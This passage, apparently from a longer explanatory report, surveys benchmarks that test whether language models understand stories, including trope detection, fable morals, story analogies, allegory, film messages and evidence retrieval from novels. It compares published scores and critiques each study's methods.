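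Su and colleagues also found that chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's score on 36 individual tropes, even though it raised the overall score. They attribute this to hallucination, where the model invented or exaggerated parts of the plot. For example, a model might count parents arguing with their children as the trope Abusive Parents.

Su and colleagues then read the model's reasons for 30 correct "yes" answers and judged 13 of the reasons unsound. Their example is Chekhov's Gunman, a character who seems unimportant when introduced but matters later. In a film about an epidemic, an employee of an animal-testing facility smuggles out an infected monkey and spreads the virus. The model's stated reason was that he seems a minor character at first. The researchers object that nobody would think an employee of such a place unimportant in a film about a biological disaster.

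That objection is reasonable, but so is the model's reading, and the TVTropes volunteers did list the trope. The paper gives no criteria for a sound reason and doesn't say whether a second person checked the verdicts. The figure of 13 in 30 shows that a correct answer on this test is poor evidence of a correct reading, but it is too rough to use as an estimate of how often a model gives a correct answer without a correct reading.

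### Easy and hard tropes

These were GPT-4's best and worst tropes on the full test, with the plain prompt and one question at a time.

| Easiest | F1 | Hardest | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downer Ending | 55.44 | Chekhov's Gunman | 6.56 |
| Driven to Suicide | 47.72 | Jerkass Has a Point | 6.90 |
| Off with His Head! | 46.51 | Precision F-Strike | 8.33 |
| Eye Scream (an injury to the eye) | 45.45 | Stealth Pun | 8.51 |
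| Abusive Parents | 45.45 | Big "NO!" | 9.52 |

In Su and colleagues' interpretation, the easy tropes mostly involve explicit actions or outcomes, such as a beheading, while the hard ones require the model to grasp something implicit or combine different parts of the plot. Chekhov's Gunman fits the description of a hard trope well, as does Jerkass Has a Point, in which an unpleasant character turns out to be right.

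Some of the hard tropes are hard for a simpler reason. Precision F-Strike is a single well-timed swear word, and Big "NO!" is a character screaming "no" in anguish. A synopsis would rarely mention either, so the model has almost no evidence for them, however well it reads. Downer Ending, the easiest trope, also fits the division badly, since recognising a bleak ending requires judging what it meant for the characters.

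The ranking also partly reflects how common each trope is. Chang and colleagues report that the rarest trope in the test set appears in 3.63% of synopses and the most common in 34.06%, so answering "yes" every time would score about 7 on the rarest and 51 on the most common. Su and colleagues compare the hardest tropes with the overall random score of 13.97, but a fair comparison would use a separate baseline for each trope.

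Comparing GPT-4 with MulCom on the same trope controls for how common the trope is and for evidence missing from the synopses, since both systems read the same ones. GPT-4 did better than MulCom on tropes that a single scene can reveal, including The Alcoholic, Cool Car and Off with His Head! It did worse on Chekhov's Gunman, Hypocritical Humor and Brick Joke, in which a seemingly irrelevant detail returns much later as a punchline. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-4 had trouble connecting distant events. It isn't decisive, because MulCom was trained on TVTropes labels and could have learned the kinds of films that volunteers tend to tag with Brick Joke without connecting a joke to its punchline.

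### The injection test

Su and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was matching keywords. To check, they adapted a method that Robin Jia and Percy Liang used in 2017 to fool reading-comprehension systems by inserting sentences. They chose three tropes that each require two elements. For each trope, they took a passage meant to contain only one element from another film's synopsis and inserted it into 30 synopses. The insertion should not have changed the correct answer, so a model that could recognise the trope should have given the same answer with or without it.

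| Trope | What it requires | What the inserted passage should lack | Attacks that worked, plain prompt | Attacks that worked, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant Lies | A lie that is obvious | Obviousness | 63.33% (19 of 30) | 96.67% (29 of 30) |
| Kick the Dog | An evil act with no apparent gain | The absence of gain | 80.00% (24 of 30) | 96.67% (29 of 30) |
| Big Bad | A villain who drives the story | Driving the story | 73.33% (22 of 30) | 70.00% (21 of 30) |

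The attack misled GPT-4 most of the time. Chain of thought made GPT-4 easier to mislead on Blatant Lies and Kick the Dog and made almost no difference on Big Bad. Su and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on keywords and patterns to identify tropes, and that chain of thought makes them easier to mislead. A model that must write out a definition, a reason and a list of supporting sentences may use the inserted passage because it has to write something for each.

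The inserted passages themselves weaken the test. For Blatant Lies, a woman tells a man that she came to town mainly to visit a friend. This is a lie but not an obvious one, so the passage works as intended. For Kick the Dog, a man shoves a woman to the ground during an argument. It is hard to see what he gains, and many readers would say that the passage contains the whole trope. For Big Bad, an oil magnate plans to demolish the Muppet Studios and drill underneath, so the heroes set off to find Kermit the Frog. The villain seems to drive the story within the passage. One could fairly object that he doesn't drive the plot of the film that received the insertion, but that distinction is finer than the test assumes.

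The prompts also encouraged GPT-4 to say yes, because they asked whether the trope was "related to the article", and a synopsis with a scheming oil magnate is at least related to Big Bad. Su and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 had said yes to the same synopses before the insertion, what happened when they inserted an irrelevant passage, or how human readers answered. Blatant Lies is the most convincing case, because the inserted passage lacks an element of the trope and chain of thought added ten errors in 30. This case shows that a plausible fragment could sway GPT-4, but not how much more easily than it would sway a person.

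### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published TiMoS results for a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how well today's reasoning models would do. *Investigating Video Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Tropes in Movies* (2024) reused part of the dataset but paired it with the films themselves, so it tests video understanding as well as plot understanding.

In *Narrative Structure in Tropes*, Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) analysed the sitcom *Friends*. They relied on TVTropes volunteers to identify the tropes in each episode because, they wrote, automatic detection "remains challenging". They gave language models the narrower task of finding the dialogue that matched a trope already known to be in an episode, with the volunteers' explanation of how the episode used it. Two human judges accepted 45 of 50 answers from a GPT-4-class model, 35 from Gemini and 32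 from LLaMA. Finding the evidence for a trope is evidently much easier when someone has already explained what to look for, whereas in TiMoS the model has to decide whether the trope is present.

The other study, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), did test recent models, but on a different task. In September 2026, it repeated a test from *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023), in which models had to identify a film character's type, such as the coward or the absent-minded professor, from the character's lines alone. Ibrahim and Zaki gave 19 language models 114 possible answers and scored them by macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every category so that rare types count as much as common ones.

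Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best with 26.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 25.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.7. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 3.0. The best score is far above chance with so many options, but it was the lowest top score across the study's 18 tasks, most of which had only a few possible answers. The OpenAI and Google models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may be capable of more.

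Ibrahim and Zaki list a score of 44.9 for GPT-4 from the 2023 study, but it can't be on the same scale as the newer scores, so it doesn't show that models have got worse at this task. The same set of older results gives 36.9 for random guessing, when a random choice among even the 72 types in the original task would be right about 1.4% of the time. The model also sees only a character's lines, not the plot. It can't tell from these whether a coward becomes brave by the end, so a low score is weak evidence of how well it would follow the story.

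## Can models infer a theme, a moral or a hidden meaning?

In the trope test, a model gets a named pattern and has to judge whether a plot fits it. Saying what a story is about is more open-ended, because the reader has to come up with the idea as well as recognize it. Fables are a convenient place to start because they are short and most come with a moral, which researchers can use as an answer key.

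### The moral of a fable

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) contains 709 fables and very short stories, mainly by Aesop and later writers in the same tradition. The average fable is 133 words long. A model reads one and picks its moral from five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

Each of the four wrong options tests for a different shortcut. One is the real moral of another fable with similar characters, which a model might choose if it associates wolves, for example, with a certain lesson. Another is the moral of a different fable, with added adjectives that describe the characters in this one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the other two, one from only a list of the characters' traits and the other from only the first tenth of the story.

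In "The Wolf and the Crane", a wolf has a bone stuck in his throat and promises a reward to whoever removes it. A crane puts her head into his mouth and pulls it out. When she asks for the reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, since he let her take her head out unharmed. Marcuzzo and colleagues don't label the five options by type, but the wording makes it fairly easy to guess where each one came from.

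| Option | Probable origin | How it fits the fable |
|---|---|---|
| "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." | The fable's own moral | It covers the promise, the service and the refusal |
| "There is nothing more valuable than liberty." | Another fable with similar characters | Nobody in this fable is captive |
| "Unity is mankind's greatest good, while ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing." | Another fable, with "ungrateful" and "brave" added | The added words suit the characters, but the lesson doesn't |
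| "Gratitude can turn pain into promise." | The characters' traits | The wolf shows no gratitude |
| "Desperation can turn foes into allies." | The opening of the fable | It holds until the crane asks for her reward |

The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large, closed | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | Large, closed | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large, closed | 80.7 |
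| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large, open | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Large, open | 70.6 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning, small | 66.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Large, open | 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small, open | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small, open | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Small, open | 28.4 |

The best models were right about five times in six. The wrong option that nearly every model chose most often was the one GPT-4o had written from the opening of the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it for 6.8% of the fables, and each of the other three wrong options for less than 4%. So when large models were wrong, they tended to pick a moral that fitted part of the story, and were seldom misled by matching animals or adjectives.

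Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that model size matters more than reasoning ability on this task. The effect of size is clear, since Llama 3.3 70B scored about 45 points higher than Mistral 7B. The evidence about reasoning is much thinner, because the study tested only two reasoning models, once each. One of them, o3-mini, did badly, but it is also small. The other, DeepSeek R1, scored 6.4 points higher than V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. This is the closest the study comes to a fair comparison, and it suggests that reasoning training helped somewhat.

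No human score is available for comparison. Five people with graduate-level education checked the answers, two to each fable, and the researchers had to replace a moral or a wrong option in 152 of the 709 fables. About one fable in five therefore had no single clear answer at first, although fables are supposed to have an obvious point.

Contamination is also a serious concern, since Aesop's morals are all over the web. Replacing the characters with others, such as a mountain with a volcano, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.8 points, so the model was not just recalling which moral goes with which animal. It could still have recognized a famous plot, and Marcuzzo and colleagues say newly written stories would be a better test.

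### Contradictory answers about the same fable

A model that understands a fable should give consistent answers however the question is asked. In one variant of their test, Marcuzzo and colleagues showed the models one moral at a time and asked whether it fit the fable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 92.1% of the correct morals, but only 53.4% of the morals it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted an average of 1.72 morals per fable (0.921 / 0.534), of which about 0.8 were wrong.

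In another variant, the researchers replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". Scores fell sharply because the models usually chose a wrong moral instead. GPT-4o did best with 30.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.8% to 17.3%.

Comparing the two variants shows how often a model contradicted itself. In 21% of the cases where GPT-4o picked a wrong moral instead of "None of the other options", it had already rejected that moral as false. The figure was 18% for DeepSeek R1 and 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Marcuzzo and colleagues summarize these results as a contradiction rate of roughly 20% for the best models. These percentages are shares of each model's wrong picks. As a share of all the fables, GPT-4o's rate is about 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model on the main test, contradicted itself in 38% of its wrong picks.

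A model can be consistent without judging morals well. Mistral 7B was 99% consistent because it called almost every moral true. Models' reluctance to answer "none" may also have little to do with stories. Marcuzzo and colleagues took the format from general research on multiple-choice tests, where models also tend to choose the least bad option. Without a test of the same format on, say, arithmetic questions, it is hard to tell how much of the collapse in performance reflects a weak grasp of morals.

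They also added empty sentences to the fables, such as "It is what it is", and put a matching moral among the options ("Accept things as they are"). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 71.7% when the fables had one such sentence at each end, changed characters and some added adjectives. The model chose one of the added morals for about 11% of the fables, close to the size of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B was much easier to mislead with a sentence at the end than with one at the beginning. Giving weight to the last line is reasonable, though, because fables often close with a maxim that states the moral.

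Three models also wrote their own morals, which human checkers rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.83, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.76 and Llama 3.3 70B 3.66. A 3 means that the moral captures part of the message, and a 4 means that it fits well but doesn't capture all of it. In one fable, two roosters fight, and the winner crows from a rooftop until an eagle takes him. All three models wrote some version of "pride comes before a fall". They did worse when the original moral was further from the events. Another fable's moral is that straws show how the wind blows, meaning that small signs reveal larger things. One model wrote a moral about how strangers and close acquaintances see a person, which fitted the plot but missed the general point.

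### Stories with the same meaning

Two stories with different characters and settings can make the same point. Asking a model to match such stories tests whether it understands their theme without requiring it to state the theme.

Psychologists distinguish near analogies, which share surface content as well as structure, from far analogies, which share only structure. A near analogy to the story of Anton, the ferryman who gives up his trade to learn to read, is a story about a coachman who can't read and helps to build the railway that will replace him. A far analogy might be about a surgeon who gives up her practice to learn the language she has always pretended to speak. A story about a ferryman who sues the council over a new bridge shares much of the surface content of Anton's but makes a different point.

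*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,096 problems of this kind, built from stories that illustrate proverbs. Each problem has a starting story and two candidates, only one of which illustrates the same proverb as the starting story. The problems vary in how closely each candidate resembles the starting story in characters, relationships, actions, goals and location. The results below are for GPT-4, given no solved examples in the prompt, and for two research assistants who answered 120 of the problems. Random guessing would score 50%.

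| Correct story | Wrong story | GPT-4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar on the surface | Different | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| Similar on the surface | Similar | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Different | Different | 57.1 | 96.8 |
| Different | Similar on the surface | 29.1 | 91.4 |

GPT-4 scored about 44% across all the far analogies, which is below chance, because of the 29.1% in the last row. On those problems it usually chose the story with similar content but a different point, rather than guessing. A simple program that picked whichever text was more similar scored 1% on the same problems. GPT-4 did better than that, but surface content clearly led it to wrong answers.

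The models improved when Sourati and colleagues showed them solved examples that first stated each story's proverb and then compared the proverbs, with the GPT models gaining up to 30 points on far analogies. Evidently, the models could often find a story's message when told to look for it, but otherwise did not base their choice on it. Even with these examples, the best model got only about halfway from chance to the human score.

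A year later, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, found much higher scores on 18 story problems that psychologists had published in 1993. In one problem's source story, a school principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers', and a teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. In the first candidate match, a ship's captain announces a vacation for himself alone, and a sailor blows up his cabin in revenge. In the second, the impatient sailor tries to blow up the cabin first, and the captain then makes the crew stay behind for repairs. The two candidates contain nearly the same people and events, but only the first has the same causes as the source story.

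People scored 84.7% on these problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.4% and GPT-4o scored 82.3%. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, Llama reached 91.5% and GPT-4o reached 88.5%. Inani and colleagues warn of a ceiling effect because these scores are so close to the maximum. Smaller versions of the same models scored between 65% and 75%.

These results don't undermine those from ARN. Both candidates in each of the 18 problems are about equally similar to the starting story, so none has the kind of tempting wrong answer that misled GPT-4. A program that only compared overall text similarity got 78% of the problems right. Llama's lead over people is little more than one problem out of 18, and the problems had been in print for three decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

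Inani and colleagues also found four problems on which the models did much worse than people. In one, a mockingbird sings to a squirrel, hoping to get some seeds, and the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In one candidate analogy, a mother refuses her son a loan because his gift is junk. In the other, she refuses because he has been wasting his time. Both candidates contain a gift, a refusal and a disappointed son, so the analogy depends on why she refuses.

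Inani and colleagues report that in earlier research, GPT-4 scored 89% on such problems when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. They therefore put the correct story first in exactly half of their runs. This removes the bias from the average score, but a model could still be getting some problems right in only one order.

### Making the abstraction explicit

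If surface content distracts models, one remedy is to remove it before comparing the stories. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model splits each story into events and writes more general descriptions of each event. A separate program then looks for the best one-to-one match between the events of two stories.

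In the worked example, Johnny has too many projects, keeps working hard and gets a raise. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload", then "struggle", and the raise becomes "work reward", then "gain". These labels let the program match Johnny's story to one about a couple whose troubles end well, even though one story takes place at work and the other at home.

With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the system scored 24% on ARN's far analogies when it matched the original event phrases and 46% when it matched the general descriptions. The higher score is still below chance and below the 52% that Qwen3-8B scored when it compared the lists of events itself. The system first beat chance on all four types of problem when the model reduced each story to a single abstract phrase. That makes sense for problems built on proverbs, but the system is then no longer matching stories event by event.

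In one story that a model got wrong, a character called Lily tells a joke to get through a hard time. The model described this as "message speech", which is accurate but misses that the joke helps her cope. Lehnert's plot units had the same problem. Khojasteh and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may well produce better abstractions.

They also criticize ARN because some of its matching stories illustrate the same proverb through opposite events, such as one about faithful children and one about unfaithful children. A reader can match these stories by their message, but not by comparing their events. This makes ARN a doubtful test of analogy in the strict sense, and a more direct test of whether a model can recognize a theme.

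### Allegory and instructions about how to read

An allegory has a deliberate hidden meaning. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* criticizes Stalin's Soviet Union through a story about farm animals and never mentions Stalin or the country. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had language models write fictional stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the events, places or people. The researchers then had other models interpret the stories and counted how often those models identified the intended event.

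The researchers varied the role that they gave the interpreting model. Only the historian's instructions told it to look for historical connections.

| Role | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary critic | 61.5 | 44.8 | 25.6 |
| Deep reader | 44.8 | 45.0 | 25.9 |
| Historian | 93.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 |

GPT-5 identified the event in fewer than half of the cases in the role of a deep reader and in nearly all of them in the role of a historian. Because the stories were the same, the model was able to work out the hidden meaning in most of the cases it missed as a deep reader, but did not state it. Similarly, GPT-4 matched far analogies much better after examples that spelled out the proverbs.

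Giving models the author's name also helped. GPT-5's score rose from 61.5% to 70.0% as a critic and from 44.8% to 57.4% as a deep reader. The researchers chose names that suited the event, such as an Indian name for an event in Indian history. Some of the gain therefore came from a hint about the country, although human readers use such clues as well.

A low score in the critic's role does not necessarily mean a bad reading. A perceptive account of power and betrayal in *Animal Farm* would fail this test if it didn't mention Stalin. Ahuja and colleagues also had no human readers for comparison, and they did not intend the stories to be very subtle. The results are better evidence of what models look for than of how deeply they can read.

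Models seem to have more trouble hiding a meaning than finding one. In a game based on *Dixit*, a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players find the right picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best player overall, gave clues so obvious that everyone found the picture 59% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 75% of the time. For a picture of a dragon with several heads, GPT-5's clue was "Too many heads of department". The other players were also language models, so their success is slight evidence that models can understand puns.

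### A film's plot and its message

*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) comes closer than these tests to directly comparing how well models follow a story with how well they say what it means. It gave nine models the complete subtitles of 1,012 films and asked for the basic plot (the main characters, their situation and the conflict), a synopsis (the whole story, including the ending) and a key message (one moral, social or emotional lesson). Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

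| Model | Plot | Synopsis | Key message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.16 | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.10 | 3.40 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.91 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.45 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.21 | 1.67 | 2.20 |

All nine models scored lower on the key message than on the plot, by about a point for the two best. This fits the idea that themes are harder than events, but six of the nine scored even lower on the synopsis, which is also about events. According to the scoring model's notes, about 80% of the synopses left out a major event and 71% invented one. Retelling a whole film from its dialogue is also hard because subtitles don't identify the speakers or describe what is on screen.

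Better models improve less on key messages than on plot. From Llama 4 Scout to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the plot score rises by 1.95 points and the synopsis score by 1.67, but the key-message score rises by only 0.91. Progress on themes may be slower. The scoring could also produce this pattern, because a film can support several good messages and the reference contains only one. A model that gives a different message will lose points however well it argues for it. A model may also have learned the plot of a famous film from its training data, which would raise the plot scores most.

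Nayeem and colleagues checked the scores against an independent judge, and the two were within one point 98.4% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, and it doesn't show whether a low-scoring message was wrong or just different. There are no human scores for the same task, so a 3.1 could be poor or about what a thoughtful viewer would get.

### Finding the evidence for a critic's claim

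The best evidence that models can handle literary meaning comes from a task with whole novels. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) took passages of published criticism on seven novels, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and removed a quotation from each passage. Given the full novel and the criticism, a model had to supply the missing quotation, which requires understanding the critic's claim and finding the lines that support it. The answer is easy to check, which is rare for questions about interpretation.

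One of the two researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, attempted 40 of the 292 examples. The models' scores here come from a prompt that asked them to explain their choice before stating it.

| Reader | 40 shared examples (%) | All 292 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| Human expert | 55.0 | Not attempted |
| o3 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
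| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 29.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 of the 40 quotations and the expert found 22. (The paper's abstract gives the expert's score as 50%, but its results give 55%.) A difference of three quotations is too small to show that the model outperforms the expert, and one expert can't represent all experts. The result is still strong, given that the expert had a searchable copy of each novel and took about 12 minutes per example, while Gemini took about 45 seconds.

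Memory probably doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o had presumably also seen these famous novels in training and found fewer than a quarter of the quotations. Still, the novels and much of the criticism are likely to be in the training data, and Thai and Iyyer did not automatically remove the examples they flagged as ones GPT-4 could answer without the book. A bigger worry is that the models tended to quote too much. Gemini's answers averaged three times the length of the real quotation, compared with about twice for the expert, and a longer passage is more likely to include the right lines.

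The task is also easier than interpretation in one important respect, because the critic has already said what the scene is about, such as class or guilt, and the model only has to find the scene that fits. The result is therefore compatible with the allegory test, in which GPT-5 did far better once it was told what kind of meaning to look for.

Some of the mistakes were reasonable. For one passage about *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the expert chose the same wrong quotation, which suited the critic's argument well. The models' mistake on a passage about *The Scarlet Letter* was less reasonable. The critic calls Roger Chillingworth a villain out of melodrama, and mentions his clothes and stoop before the missing quotation and the moment he recognizes Hester Prynne after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his odd clothes and uneven shoulders. The expert considered those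 lines but chose the quotation the critic had used, in which horror writhes across his face like a snake, because it was more melodramatic.

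## Can models connect events that lie far apart in a book?

In Thai and Iyyer's test, the scene that the model needed was all in one place, and a critic had already described it. But many questions about novels can't be answered from a single passage. To judge whether a character ever forgave her brother, a reader might have to combine a quarrel in chapter 3, an unanswered letter in chapter 20 and an empty seat at a funeral near the end. Researchers call combining evidence in this way global reasoning.

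### Paired claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha (from "a novel challenge"), the best-known test of global reasoning. Twenty-three people wrote claims about 67 books they had read, which average about 98,500 words each. All but four of the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned about them in training.

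The readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book and one claim, explains its reasoning briefly, and answers true or false. It judges the other claim separately and gets credit only if both answers are correct, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

GPT-4o did best of the eleven models in the study, getting 55.8% of its pairs right. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, and none of the five open-weight models did better than guessing. The usual figure for people, 97.4%, comes from readers of six of the books who checked 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148.

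The human score counts single claims and the model scores count pairs, so they aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o judged about 77% of single claims correctly. If the 152 claims made up 76 pairs, people got at least 72 of those pairs right, or 94.7%. The gap is therefore large by either measure, at about 20 points for claims and nearly 40 for pairs. Differences in taste can't explain it, as they might explain a disagreement about a story's moral, because readers almost always agreed on the answers.

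GPT-4o judged 617 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim. The published totals show that it got 478 of the true claims right, 468 of the false claims right, and both right in 344 pairs. It therefore got only the true claim right in 134 pairs, only the false claim right in 124, and both wrong in 15.

| GPT-4o's verdicts on a pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 344 |
| Called both claims true | 134 |
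| Called both claims false | 124 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

Random guessing would have put about 154 pairs in each row. GPT-4o got only 15 pairs backwards, and in the other 258 of its 273 failures it gave the same verdict on two contradictory claims. A model that had confidently misread the plot would get pairs backwards much more often. GPT-4o seems instead to have grasped the disputed detail too weakly for it to change the answer. This pattern also helps explain how some models scored below 25%, since a model that calls every claim true gets no pairs right.

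*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025), a study of training models on claims about books, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview by then led NoCha with 67.4%, a clear improvement but still far below human performance. Because o1-preview dates from 2024, its score is a poor guide to what the reasoning models of 2026 can do.

### What the failures looked like

One pair of claims is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. Nusis, a specialist known as an Apoth, examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest belonging to Rona. The true claim is that, despite her skills, she can't work out what type of portal the key opens. The false claim is that her skills let her work it out. On NoCha's website, the reader explains that the object is the cure for dappleglass poisoning, not a key, so Nusis was looking for a portal that didn't exist.

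To understand this, a reader has to connect where the object came from, the failed examination and the discovery of what the object really is. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key did not come from Rona's chest, but accepted that it did when judging the false claim. This shows why the claims come in pairs, but it is a weaker example of a failure to connect distant events, because the model contradicted itself about a plain fact, where the key was found. A reader could also label both claims correctly from Nusis's failure alone, without learning about the cure.

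A pair about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder* is a better example. The claim is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. Emily's baby, Laura, grows up in an adoptive family and has a daughter, Annie, and in the present-day chapters John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Together, these facts show that John was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the claim false on the grounds that the text never explicitly stated who the father was.

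Some other failures had little to do with distance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim about a benevolent ghost in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* on the grounds that the book does not explicitly call the ghost entirely benevolent. The model did not infer this from the evidence in its own response, which stated that the ghost plays music and helps the heroine.

Models also sometimes reached correct verdicts for bad reasons. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read. When the verdict was correct, the explanation was wrong 16.9% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For one murder mystery in which the victim was poisoned, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about the early clues but cited a bloodied handprint from a passage about what prologues usually contain.

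### One sentence or the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, readers noted how much of the book was needed to check the claims. The table shows how the six closed models did with the whole book, and how GPT-4o did with 50 excerpts (about 17% of a book on average) chosen by a simple keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs (%) | Six closed models, whole book (%) | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts (%) |
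|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| One longer passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| The book as a whole | 47.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

The models did worse as the evidence became more spread out. This is the study's most direct support for the idea that global reasoning is a separate difficulty, but the top row represents only about 15 pairs, so the 18-point gap between it and the bottom row is a rough estimate. The score in the top row is also surprisingly low. In the standard "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide an out-of-place sentence in a long text and ask about it. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on that test at a similar length, but on NoCha, GPT-4 Turbo got 40.2% of pairs right. A sentence about a novel's plot, surrounded by thousands of others about the same people, is evidently much harder to use than one unrelated to its surroundings.

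When GPT-4o was given only five excerpts found by search, it got 46.7% of the claim pairs right when a single sentence could settle them, but 25.9% when they depended on the book as a whole, which is about what guessing would achieve. More excerpts helped with both. Searching works when the claim shares words with the sentence that settles it, and is less useful when the reader has to know the story to see which passages matter.

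### Does this past fit this character?

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be a test that a model can't pass by remembering a plot summary. Two language models invented backstories for 40 supporting characters in 13 novels, and people who had read the novels several times decided whether each backstory fit. The model being tested has to make the same decision in 795 cases, some in English and some in Chinese.

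Some backstories contradict a single detail. In one, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London, but in the novel he is born in Cambridge. Others are harder to reject. In one of these, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, was a Jesuit in Goa who became an expert on poisons by secretly studying an Indian medical text. No single detail rules this out, but according to the annotators, he never shows any such expertise in the novel, and he doesn't speak Hindi. To reject this backstory, a reader has to notice that something never happens, which can't be found by searching for a passage.

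Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the cases need evidence from more than one part of the book. This matches the share of cases that the annotators did not label as local contradictions (701 of 795), so the figure appears to include every backstory that fits the novel. Including them is defensible, because confirming that nothing conflicts means considering everything the character does, but 164 of them are side stories with little bearing on the plot. Among the backstories that contradict the novel, 74% are global contradictions.

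Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on the full set, with a macro-F1 of 65.1. People scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 cases. The researchers also checked whether correct answers on that sample had sound reasons, using each system's most accurate run.

| Reader | Source of information | Correct answers (%) | Correct, with sound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The book | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory | 68.7 | 43 |
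| DeepSeek R1 | Memory | 65.0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Excerpts from the book | 66.0 | 47 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | The web | 63 | 51 |

People nearly always had good reasons for their correct answers, but more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers lacked them. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so the models' lead over chance was modest, and some of it may have been luck.

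None of the models read a whole novel. They either worked from memory or saw 40 excerpts totaling about 20,000 tokens, while the books in a comparison by Yu and colleagues averaged 408,000 tokens. People could consult the book. The gap of more than 15 points is therefore between readers with the text and models without most of it, and it doesn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed to connect the evidence if given all of it. The excerpts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the full set from 65.1 to 60.7. Yu and colleagues observed that models with excerpts tended to reject too many backstories over minor or debatable inconsistencies, which is a natural mistake for a reader who has seen only fragments.

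The answers are also a little less certain than NoCha's. The annotators disagreed about one backstory, which implied that a monk in a martial-arts novel is about 120 years old when he appears in the novel. Several healthy fighters in the novel are over 100, so whether 120 is too old for the best of them is a matter of judgment.

Yu and colleagues also write that language models have "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha, though people scored 97%. That part consists of classic novels that are out of copyright, which models know from training. GPT-4o correctly judged 80.2% of a sample of the claims about them without seeing the books. This shows how much a model can get from memory, so success on the public part is no evidence that models can now follow a new novel.

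### Length without extra difficulty

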